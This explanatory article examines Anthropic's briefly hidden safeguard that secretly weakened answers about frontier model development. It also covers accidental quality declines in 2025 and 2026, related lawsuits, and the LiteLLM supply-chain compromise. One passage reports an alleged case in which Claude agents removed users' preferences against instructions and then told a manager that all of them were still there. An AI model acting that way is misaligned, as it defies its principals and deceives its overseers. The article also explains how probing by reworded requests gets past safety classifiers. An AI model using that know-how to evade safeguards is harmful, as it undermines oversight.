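The hidden safeguard covered a fourth subject, the development of frontier (the most capable) language models, including work such as building the systems that train a model across many machines or designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic has since removed the original description from its system card, but *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blog post by thezvi on the release, quotes it. Anthropic said there that, unlike the other three safeguards, including the one for distillation, this one would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would "not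 fall back to a different model". Instead, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning".

| Subject of the request | At launch on 9 June | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | No change |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | No change |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | No change |
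| Frontier model development | Fable 5 answers at reduced effectiveness, without a notice | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice |

The table describes Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised after the reversal, says that developers who call Fable 5 from their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to let another model take over. If they have, the response records the change.

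### Three ways to weaken an answer

In *prompt modification*, the company changes the text that the model receives. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 why a training run across 2,000 chips keeps stalling. The company's software could add an instruction to keep the advice general. The engineer would never see the instruction, and the reply might look like it came from a model that is weak at such problems.

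*Steering vectors* change the calculation instead of the text. As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*, which represents what the model has worked out so far. Steering adds another list, *v*, so that the next layer receives

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength. Researchers often find *v* by running the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as competent and careless answers to the same questions, and subtracting the average *h* of one set from that of the other. Adding the result pushes the model toward one kind of answer and away from the other.

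*Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* gives the model a small amount of further training without changing most of its weights. In a common version, the original table of weights *W* stays as it is and the training produces two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With a width of 16, *B* and *A* together contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many. A company can store this add-on alongside the main model and apply it only to flagged requests.

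Steering and fine-tuning leave the request unchanged but alter the model itself, so they are model substitution even though no second model was involved. Prompt modification alters only the request. All three would mislead the engineer with the stalled training run equally.

Anthropic did not explain in the quoted passage which method it used for which requests or how much worse the answers became. It does report, in the system card's chapter on model welfare (whether the model itself might suffer), that early prototypes of the safeguard caused "repeated reasoning failures" and apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase apparent distress, but that finding does not show how often it made the model reason badly.

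### Three requests in ten thousand

In the withdrawn passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The figure in the press is therefore genuine, but it was Anthropic's own forecast, published on launch day. The revised card omits it, and outsiders could not have checked it because they could not see which requests the safeguard affected.

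Some customers might also have been affected much more than the average. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the altered traffic and each sent an average number of requests, Anthropic would have altered 30% of their requests (0.03% divided by 0.1%). Laboratories that train models probably send far more requests than the average, which would lower that share. Even so, a team working on training systems had more reason to worry than the average rate of three requests in ten thousand implies.

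### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic restricted this work because it thought Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the restriction. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

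If, for example, each rewording of a forbidden request has an independent 5% chance of slipping past the classifier, someone who tries 50 rewordings has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% chance of getting at least one through. When the safeguard displays a notice for each request it catches, they can recognise a success because no notice appears. To prevent this, the company has to flag a much wider range of requests, including many harmless ones. If the safeguard is hidden, they get 50 plausible answers and have to work out which came from the model at full strength.

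This is a real advantage, mostly for ordinary users whose harmless requests a wider classifier would have caught. But it is probably smaller for model development than for most subjects, because an engineer can run the code that Fable 5 writes and measure how fast a model trains. The laboratories Anthropic most wanted to slow down are good at such measurements, and Anthropic had told them in the system card that there was something to look for. A student with one training run and nothing to compare it with was much more likely to believe a bad answer.

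To discourage probing, Anthropic later also began charging for some refusals, even when the model has produced no output. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an Anthropic help page, says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It applies to biology, distillation and frontier model development, where Anthropic reports its lowest rates of false alarms. Someone who tries 50 rewordings now pays for the refused attempts. A customer whom the classifier flags by mistake also pays, but knows about it.

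### Evaluations, appeals and motives

According to WinBuzzer, researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort evaluations. Anyone who measured Fable 5's skill at designing training systems during those days could have unknowingly recorded a score that was too low. Comparisons with other models that used this score would then have been wrong too, much as published papers may contain wrong results from unofficial resellers.

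Visible fallback also distorts scores, but evaluators can count how often it happens. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, and that Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of the trials, so the score reflects both models. Mythos 5, without the safeguards that caused the fallback, scored 88%. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that every independent evaluation it covers had some prompts refused or sent to Opus 4.8. The testers knew about these cases and could report them.

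A customer also can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, could investigate and report a problem because he knew that a classifier had flagged his requests. *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, which sells automated code review, says the classifier fired in six sessions in a row when he had typed only "hello". He traced the likely cause to text his software sent with every request, including the name of a database on the global burden of disease, and then filed a public report. Anthropic now says that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, which fits Famulare's diagnosis.

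If the biology safeguard had been hidden, Famulare would have received slightly worse answers and might have blamed the model, and Anthropic would not have received his report. This weakens the company's claim of "very few false positives", because customers are one of the main sources of information about false positives, and customers affected by a hidden safeguard would not have known there was anything to report.

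The objection about motive is harder to settle. Goldman (2026) notes in *Fortune* that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. A company in that position gains if its best model doesn't help competitors. In the system card, Anthropic points out that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and one heading refers to the original measures as "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic also admits there that it is uncertain how severe the risk from faster AI development is.

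Both motives would lead to the same restriction, so the choice of subject doesn't show which one applied. The safety concern could still be valid if the motive was commercial. But a commercial motive gives customers a reason to want outside checks, and hiding the safeguard removed the easiest one. Secrecy also doesn't seem more necessary for protecting a business than for protecting the public. A company with either motive could have sent the request to Opus 4.8 and said so, as Anthropic soon did.

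### The reversal

Anthropic abandoned the hidden safeguard within the week. Goldman's article of 10 June reports that the company had already withdrawn the policy, and Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. It is less clear when the company switched the safeguard off. The announcement that Willison reproduces promised visible fallback "starting this week", with part of the change for developers to follow a few days later.

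Anthropic called its decision "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It did not withdraw its claim that hidden safeguards can be narrower, but it now said users should be able to see which safeguards exist and why, even if visible ones catch more harmless requests. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop its restrictions on model development. The restrictions remain in force, and Anthropic lists distributed training systems, chip design and some low-level programming for unusual chips among the subjects that may lead to a switch.

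Users can now turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation and they decide what to do next. They can also report a wrong decision. Later releases narrowed the checks somewhat. According to Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests. The figure is Anthropic's own and counts all blocks, including justified ones.

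### Disclosure on page 13

Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard in its system card before anyone caught it. Fortune (2026) describes the guardrail as "buried" in a "319-page safety document", which is a little harsh, since the section on new safeguards starts on page 13, in the introduction. On launch day, a commenter quoted the passage in a Hacker News thread titled *System Card*, 52 minutes after someone posted the link.

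The launch announcement is harder to defend. In it, Anthropic promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn", and the main text then covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Few customers read system cards, and one who read only the announcement would have believed that every intervention came with a notice.

Even customers who had read page 13 would have known only that Anthropic might weaken some answers about model development, not whether it had weakened the one in front of them. An engineer who got poor advice about a stalled training run couldn't tell a hidden safeguard from an ordinary mistake. Disclosing the policy in the card was useful because it let critics attack the policy and get it reversed within days, but it did not notify the people whose answers Anthropic altered. A short notice on each altered reply would have helped them more than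 any amount of detail in the card.

OpenAI's page on Codex had a milder form of the same weakness. It described the rerouting and named the replacement model, but until the notices appeared, subscribers had to read a log to find out whether their requests had been rerouted.

### Alleged silent switching in Claude Code

Hyrax alleges that Claude Code, Anthropic's counterpart to Codex, replaced Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 after ordinary classifier flags "with no notification to the user", and that Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours. If so, the supposedly visible safeguards were also hidden, at least from programmers.

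Anthropic's statements contradict the allegation. Its launch announcement promised to tell users about every switch, and help text quoted by Constellation Research lists Claude Code among the products that show a notice and label the reply with the model that wrote it. In announcing the reversal, Anthropic said flagged requests on model development would now fall back visibly, "the same as our safeguards for cyber and bio". The comparison implies that the company believed those safeguards were already visible. Hyrax also sells a product for companies that worry about which model wrote their code.

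The complaint may still have some merit. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded a switch in a separate log event, so a person watching the screen could have seen a notice that a company's own program missed because it collected only the answers. Hyrax also cites Anthropic's developer guide, which says that when several agents share a task and a classifier flags one of them, only that agent moves to Opus 4.8 and the others stay on Fable 5. Hyrax therefore advises companies to check the detailed usage record for each step rather than rely on the model name at the top of the response. This advice is sound even if Claude Code always showed a notice. None of this shows that it ever failed to, and a screen recording of a switch without a notice would be much better evidence than Hyrax offers.

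Suspicion of Anthropic continued after the hidden safeguard ended. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that several developers claimed in November 2026 that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning work, which Anthropic disputes. One developer compared two image models. The one Claude had helped build still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while the one built using Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean pictures after 4,000. But a single pair of projects can differ for many reasons, including honest coding mistakes and accidentally misrouted requests.

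Jake Kozloski, the head of a dating company, published more detailed evidence. He had asked Neon a leading question, whether Claude had sabotaged his company's code. An engineer then assembled a timeline from Claude's work logs, the company's messages and the code's history. According to the company, Claude's agents removed members' skin-tone preferences against instructions, and Claude later told a manager that every preference was still there. If the timeline is accurate, this was serious misconduct by an agent, but it does not look like a hidden safeguard similar to June's. The agents recorded in logs the company could read that they acted because skin tone was a "protected" trait, and the subject was unrelated to building frontier models.

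## Faults that gave Claude users the wrong model or a degraded one

The developers who accused Claude of sabotage in November 2026 had some reason to be suspicious. Twice before, in August 2025 and spring 2026, users had complained for weeks that Claude was getting worse, and Anthropic eventually confirmed it both times. According to the company, these declines came from mistakes, unlike the deliberate rerouting of risky requests. The 2025 mistakes were in the servers that ran the models, and the 2026 ones were in the software between the user and the model.

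### Short requests on long-context servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, describes three overlapping faults. The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some short requests to separate servers it had configured to let Claude Sonnet 4 take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of all Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across machines, which unintentionally sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

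About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. A small error rate can affect that many people because most of them send many messages. If misroutings were independent, a user would have a roughly 30% chance of at least one after 45 messages at the 0.8% rate, or after two messages at 16%.

The errors tended to cluster within sessions, however, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a server had answered a request, it would probably get the follow-up requests too. If 40 of the 5,000 messages (0.8%) in 100 coding sessions of 50 messages each were misrouted at random, they would touch about 33 sessions, usually once each. With perfectly sticky routing, all 40 could fall in a single session. Some users therefore got repeated bad answers while others got none, so two colleagues could accurately report opposite experiences of Claude.

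Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September. The rollout finished on 16 September for its own platform and Google's cloud service, and on 18 September for Amazon's. Misrouting had been much rarer on the two cloud services than on Anthropic's platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

It is unclear whether the misrouted requests reached a different model. Anthropic says they went to the "wrong server type" but does not say whether the long-context servers had different weights. Kellogg (2025), an outside developer, presumes in the thread *Anthropic full postmortem* that these servers ran a differently trained version of the model. This is a plausible guess, because extra training on long texts could explain why short requests got worse answers. But a different setting could explain it too, such as one that changes how the model tracks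 word positions so that it can handle longer texts.

If the weights were different, this was accidental model substitution. If only the settings were different, it was closer to serving a quantized copy, which Cai and colleagues also count as substitution. Either way, the endpoint's replies had different probabilities from the advertised model's.

### A Thai greeting and a missing word

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible token. Separate code then discards the unlikely tokens and picks one of the rest at random. The other two faults affected this process on servers that used TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

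On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on the TPU servers behind its own API, which occasionally made them give a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the reply. Some users who wrote in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of an answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic identified the problem and undid the change.

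The remaining fault came from a repair. In December 2024, engineers noticed that their code sometimes lost the most probable token when a user set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. This happened because the model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4009, for example, round to the same 16-bit number but stay different at 32 bits. Two steps could therefore rank different tokens first, and the top token could drop out. The engineers added a workaround.

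In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic released new code that fixed the rounding and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding another bug. The code used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and with certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together) this method returned completely wrong ones. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

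Anthropic first saw this fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back that model's code on 4 September. Complaints about Opus 3 then fitted the same pattern, and the company rolled back its code on 12 September. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back that model's code too. It has since switched to an exact method.

According to Anthropic, neither fault changed the weights, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. But if a model gives "Paris" a probability of 95% and the code drops it, the user gets a word from the remaining 5% rather than the model's answer.

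### Why Anthropic missed the 2025 faults

Users started complaining in early August, when only the routing fault existed, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. It had found the early complaints hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. By then, each fault was causing different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's traffic change because the change looked routine.

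Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks, has engineers spot-check the results and tries the change on a small group of users. Anthropic admits that these evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that only checks whether the finished program works would count such a recovery as a success, even if the mistake wasted the programmer's time.

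Anthropic also says its privacy rules slowed the investigation by restricting engineers' access to conversations, especially ones users have not submitted as feedback. These rules are a good reason for being slow to diagnose a particular complaint, but a weaker one for missing the routing fault. Anthropic could have sent its own short prompts through the live service and compared the two types of server without reading anyone's conversations. Its main promise after the incident was to do something similar by continuously running quality evaluations on the systems that serve customers.

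### Three changes to Claude Code

The next round of complaints began in March 2026 and mostly concerned Claude Code. Nolan (2026) reported on them for *Fortune* on 14 April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Nine days later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributes the decline in quality to three changes in Claude Code and two related products.

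| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Claude Code sends a reasoning effort setting with each request. At high effort, the model thinks for longer, which generally improves the answer but takes more time and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster, so the company made it the default and explained why in a message inside the program. Users could switch back to high, but most did not, and some soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent.

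The bug affected Claude's record of its own reasoning, which Claude Code normally keeps in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper, but the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. For instance, Claude could decide to leave a file alone because another program depended on it, then lose that reason a few turns later and edit the file. Users noticed that Claude was forgetful and repeated itself.

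The same bug probably made subscribers' allowances run out faster. Anthropic's API temporarily stores text it has just processed, so a follow-up request that begins with the same text is cheaper. Claude Code kept deleting parts of the conversation, so its follow-up requests no longer matched the stored text.

Anthropic started investigating in early March but could not at first reproduce the problems. The discarded-reasoning bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and daily use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to find. When Anthropic later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code, along with the surrounding code needed to understand it, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

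The instruction to be brief was meant to restrain Opus 4.7, which tends to write too much. It limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

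### The same weights in a different product

Willison (2026) concluded that the faults were in the *harness*, the software that assembles requests for a model and acts on its replies, and not in the models. His blog post, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, has the same title as Anthropic's. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also reports that the model weights did not change.

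Let *q* be what the user types and *h* the harness, which turns it into a request *R* = *h*(*q*). The user then receives

*Y* = *M*(*h*(*q*)),

where *M* is the model. In spring 2026, Anthropic changed *h*. The harness sent a lower effort setting, a shorter history or an extra instruction, and the model the user had selected answered whatever arrived. That isn't model substitution, because *Y* was still a genuine reply from *M* to the request that reached it. The two token faults of August 2025 did the opposite. The request arrived intact, but the servers returned something other than a proper sample of the model's replies.

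This distinction affects what subscribers can do about a decline, though it may seem pedantic to them because they pay for *Y* and it got worse both times. In spring 2026, a programmer could have avoided all three problems by sending the same task straight to the API at high effort. That would not have helped in August 2025, when the API itself was faulty. The distinction also limits what any proof about the weights could achieve, because such a proof would have passed on every day of the Claude Code decline.

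The boundary is less clear when the provider changes a setting that the customer chose. If a developer requests high effort through the API and the provider silently applies medium, the weights are still correct, but the model is answering a different request from the one the developer sent. This breaks the condition in *VeriRouter* that an intermediary may make only permitted changes to a request, and it misleads the developer in much the same way as a smaller model would. In March, Anthropic instead changed a default, announced the change and left users a way to reverse it.

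New weights can also break a product without making the model less capable. *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control* (Panin, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of a company that builds AI computing hardware, cites tests of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of the model's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, because the later version added formatting that broke the programs receiving it. This would have been a real failure for a customer, but it is not much evidence that the model had become worse at programming.

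### The class action over spring 2026

According to Panin, subscribers have sued Anthropic over the decline in a consolidated consumer class action, *In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation*, in a federal court in California. They allege that Anthropic wrongfully degraded its Pro, Max 5x and Max 20x subscriptions, which cost $20, $100 and $200 a month, between 4 March and 6 May 2026. Anthropic was defending the case when Panin wrote on 16 November. He reports neither its arguments in court nor any ruling, so the claims remain unproven.

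Two earlier reports probably describe one of the suits behind the consolidated case, although neither makes the connection. Varona's *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (2026) reported on 27 July that a subscriber accused Anthropic of reducing access to Claude and making backend decisions that lowered its quality. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) names the plaintiff as Isabelo Pascual. His complaint also cites a change on 26 March that made five-hour usage limits run out faster at busy times on weekdays. Anthropic raised the limits on 6 May, which may be why the period in the consolidated case ends 16 days after the last fix to Claude Code.

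The plaintiffs say they paid full price for less use and poorer work, but they do not allege that a different model answered. In its April postmortem, Anthropic admits all three changes and believes that one of them drained allowances, which supports part of the plaintiffs' claim. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, and it reset usage limits for all subscribers on 23 April. Panin writes that the degradation was intentional. That is wrong about the discarded reasoning, which was a bug. It is closest to the truth about the effort setting, because Anthropic knew from its own tests that medium was slightly less capable and chose it anyway for speed.

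In a different case, *Kahn v. Anthropic*, two Max subscribers say that Anthropic misled customers by advertising "5x or 20x more usage" when weekly caps did not rise in proportion. On 6 November 2026, the court granted part of Anthropic's motion to dismiss and denied the rest, according to Justia's *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that claims of deceptive advertising, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract survived.

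Anthropic had argued that customers would understand the figures as usage per session, and pointed to disclosures on its website. The judge considered those disclosures too far removed from the main sales pages to end the case at this stage. He did not decide whether Anthropic had misled anyone, and this case does not concern the quality of Claude's answers. If the court in the degradation case reasons similarly about disclosure, the plaintiffs' complaint about the effort setting may be their weakest, because Anthropic announced that change inside the program they were using.

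## The LiteLLM compromise: malicious releases through a stolen publishing token

Supply-chain poisoning puts harmful software on the customer's own machine, whereas resellers, laboratories and faulty servers changed what happened to a request after it left the customer. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used Python package for calling models, under its real name and publishing token.

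### Why a gateway holds so many keys

LiteLLM offers a single format for calling more than 100 models. Some developers use it as a library inside their program, while others run it as a gateway that a whole company shares. Staff and applications send requests to the gateway with keys that it issues, and it forwards the requests to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider with the company's own keys. It can retry a failed request elsewhere, and its Auto Router feature picks a model for each request.

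This helps security because staff never handle the provider keys and the company can cut off one user without replacing the keys. But it also collects the keys in one place, often beside cloud logins and database passwords. Researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) point out that an attacker inside such a package can take all of these without breaking into any provider.

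The security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways exposed to the internet, and 294 of them accepted the example administrator key, "sk-1234", according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). Anyone who tried that key on one of those 294 gateways could reach the provider keys behind it.

The attackers may not have been looking for AI keys. Trend Micro concludes that their campaign did not specifically target AI and that it reached LiteLLM through the tools its developers used.

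### From a security scanner to the publishing token

Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in their build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and release their code. By early March, a criminal group called TeamPCP had stolen credentials from Aqua. Aqua replaced them over several days instead of all at once, and later said the attackers could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets.

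On 19 March, the group used an automated Aqua account to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* adds that the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's GitHub add-on. A tag is a readable name for a version, and anyone with enough control of the repository can point it to different code. GitHub accepted the changes because the account had permission to make them. Projects that kept using a redirected tag then received the attackers' code.

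LiteLLM's pipeline then ran the malicious scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's own account by its chief executive and chief technology officer, give three causes:

- The pipeline did not fix a version of Trivy, so it took whatever was newest and had no recorded hash to compare it with.
- All steps of the pipeline shared one environment.
- That environment contained long-lived secrets for publishing LiteLLM, including the token for PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

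The vulnerability scanner, Trivy, did not need the publishing token, but the pipeline made the token available to every step. Because the attackers had hijacked Trivy, a trusted process, they could read the token without defeating any check. They stole it and could then use it from anywhere.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52. PyPI checked that the token was authorized to publish LiteLLM, and it was. PyPI requires maintainers to protect their accounts with two-factor authentication, but tokens work without it so that automated systems can use them. The hashes matched when users' installers checked them, because PyPI had computed its hashes from the attackers' files.

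According to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*, neither malicious version had a matching release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository, but installers don't check for one. LiteLLM had also not yet adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived ones and would have let users see that an upload like this one did not come from the usual build process.

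### What the two versions did

Both versions searched the machine for secrets, encrypted what they found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address LiteLLM did not own but that would look harmless in a traffic log. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists the targets as passwords and keys in the program's settings, keys for logging in to other servers, credentials for the three largest cloud services, and database passwords. StepSecurity found that the malware also immediately used the cloud credentials to request more secrets from Amazon's password storage service. It tried to spread between machines in a cluster, and it installed a backdoor through which the attackers could send more software.

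The malicious versions had different triggers. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that 1.82.7 hid its code in the module that runs the gateway, so nothing happened until a program loaded that module. Version 1.82.8 added one of the configuration files that Python reads at startup to find packages. These files can also contain code that Python runs, so any Python program on the machine could start the theft, even one unrelated to LiteLLM.

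### A crash, a public report and a flood of bots

The startup file exposed the attack because it launched a new Python process, which read the same file and launched another. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, noticed the problem when the package crashed inside his code editor. Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC, 56 minutes after the upload of 1.82.8. With help from Claude, McMahon then downloaded the package again inside an isolated container, found the startup file there too, and reported it to PyPI. Willison (2026) links to McMahon's record of these steps in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*.

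Version 1.82.7, the quieter of the two, took longer to find. Attackers uploaded it first, but FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) added it to its warning only at 12:30. Without the bug in 1.82.8, the theft would probably have lasted longer, though it might still have been short. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) claims that the company's automated tools had blocked both releases within seconds. This protected Sonatype's customers, but everyone else could still install the releases.

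A public report appeared on LiteLLM's GitHub page, where users would look for a warning. At 12:44, the attackers flooded it with comments from hundreds of bots. They also used a maintainer's genuine account to close the report as "not planned", the label a project gives to a request it has considered and rejected. A user who found the report then would have seen it filled with spam and apparently dismissed by the project's owner.

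PyPI takes malware reports through its own form, which a project's maintainers do not control. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 13 reports, the first submitted 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If PyPI measured from the upload of 1.82.7, the first report came at about 11:58, well before the bots arrived. The flood therefore probably did more to keep users uninformed than to delay PyPI.

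PyPI quarantined LiteLLM. According to its notice, which Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* reproduces, nobody can install a quarantined project and its maintainers can't change it. This blocked safe versions as well as malicious ones, but also stopped the attackers from uploading a third version with the same token. By 20:15, PyPI had removed the malicious versions and lifted the quarantine.

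### Two and a half hours of exposure

Published figures for how long the malicious versions were available vary widely. LiteLLM says they were live "for about 40 minutes", but asks users to check anything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, a window of more than five hours. Sonatype reported at least two hours, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reported about three.

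PyPI reports that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine, which it places at about 13:11. This is the figure to use because PyPI received the upload and imposed the quarantine. LiteLLM and PyPI had finished deleting the files by 16:00, almost three hours after installers lost access to them. LiteLLM doesn't explain its figure of 40 minutes, which can't be right because PyPI had not yet received its first report 40 minutes after the upload. News coverage was still repeating the 40-minute figure in August.

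The difference matters when searching old logs. LiteLLM's page offers user-contributed scripts that scan a company's build records for the malicious versions. As published, they skip jobs that started after 12:44, which leaves out roughly the last 27 minutes. If the download rate was steady, about 21,000 downloads occurred in that time.

### Downloads, files and victims

PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or 258,000 in 152 minutes, so a little under half of installations were set to use the newest version instead of a fixed one. The rest were safe, as was LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway that uses fixed versions of everything it installs.

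Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because one company's pipeline may fetch a package dozens of times a day and security firms download suspicious packages to study them. The malicious code in version 1.82.7 also ran only if a program loaded the gateway module.

In August, two security companies published much larger numbers. Hudson Rock had obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen files, and CloudSEK (2026) announced results from a dataset of similar size. Australian police gave further totals later that month, but those totals cover everything the police attribute to TeamPCP.

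| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 119,000 | PyPI | Downloads of the two malicious versions |
| 433,909 | Hudson Rock | Files in the stolen archive |
| 118,829 | Hudson Rock | Captures from build machines that it could link to a company |
| 2,488 | Hudson Rock | Corporate internet domains linked to those captures |
| About 434,000 | CloudSEK | Build pipelines "linked to the exposure" |
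| Over 2,500 | CloudSEK | Organisations "potentially affected" |
| Over 1,000 | Australian Federal Police | Organisations hit by the whole TeamPCP campaign |

CloudSEK's count of 434,000 pipelines is more than three and a half times PyPI's download count. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) describes CloudSEK's dataset as built from about 434,000 stolen files, so CloudSEK seems to have counted each file as a pipeline. One installation could produce several files, because the malicious code in version 1.82.8 ran each time Python started.

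The count of organisations is more useful but could be too high or too low. In one capture, an email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, while the server names pointed to its subsidiary AdsWizz. Many other files contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owner, so some organisations may have lost secrets without appearing in any list.

Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, confirmed with several of the organisations that the data was genuine, which establishes the theft in their cases. CloudSEK stresses that appearing in the data does not prove a breach at the other organisations listed. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* bases "biggest ever" on the same count, which can't support that claim.

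### What thieves did with the credentials

TeamPCP used stolen credentials to poison more software. *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes *Wired*'s description of the method, in which the group plants malware in a tool for programmers, steals the publishing credentials of programmers who install it, and then poisons their tools as well. On 27 March, three days after the malicious LiteLLM releases, the group published malicious versions of Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. The Telnyx attack may not have resulted from the LiteLLM compromise. PyPI traces the exposed tokens for both packages to Trivy, so the group may have had the Telnyx token before anyone installed LiteLLM 1.82.7.

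It is much harder to say how often anyone used secrets from LiteLLM's users to enter their systems. The opportunity lasted for months. According to Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026), a company told Beaumont after the August reports that it had replaced all its secrets long ago, but he found that almost all of them still worked. He described the company as one of the largest technology firms in the United States. CloudSEK adds that security teams struggle to notice intruders who log in with valid credentials. A lack of reported break-ins is therefore weak evidence that none happened.

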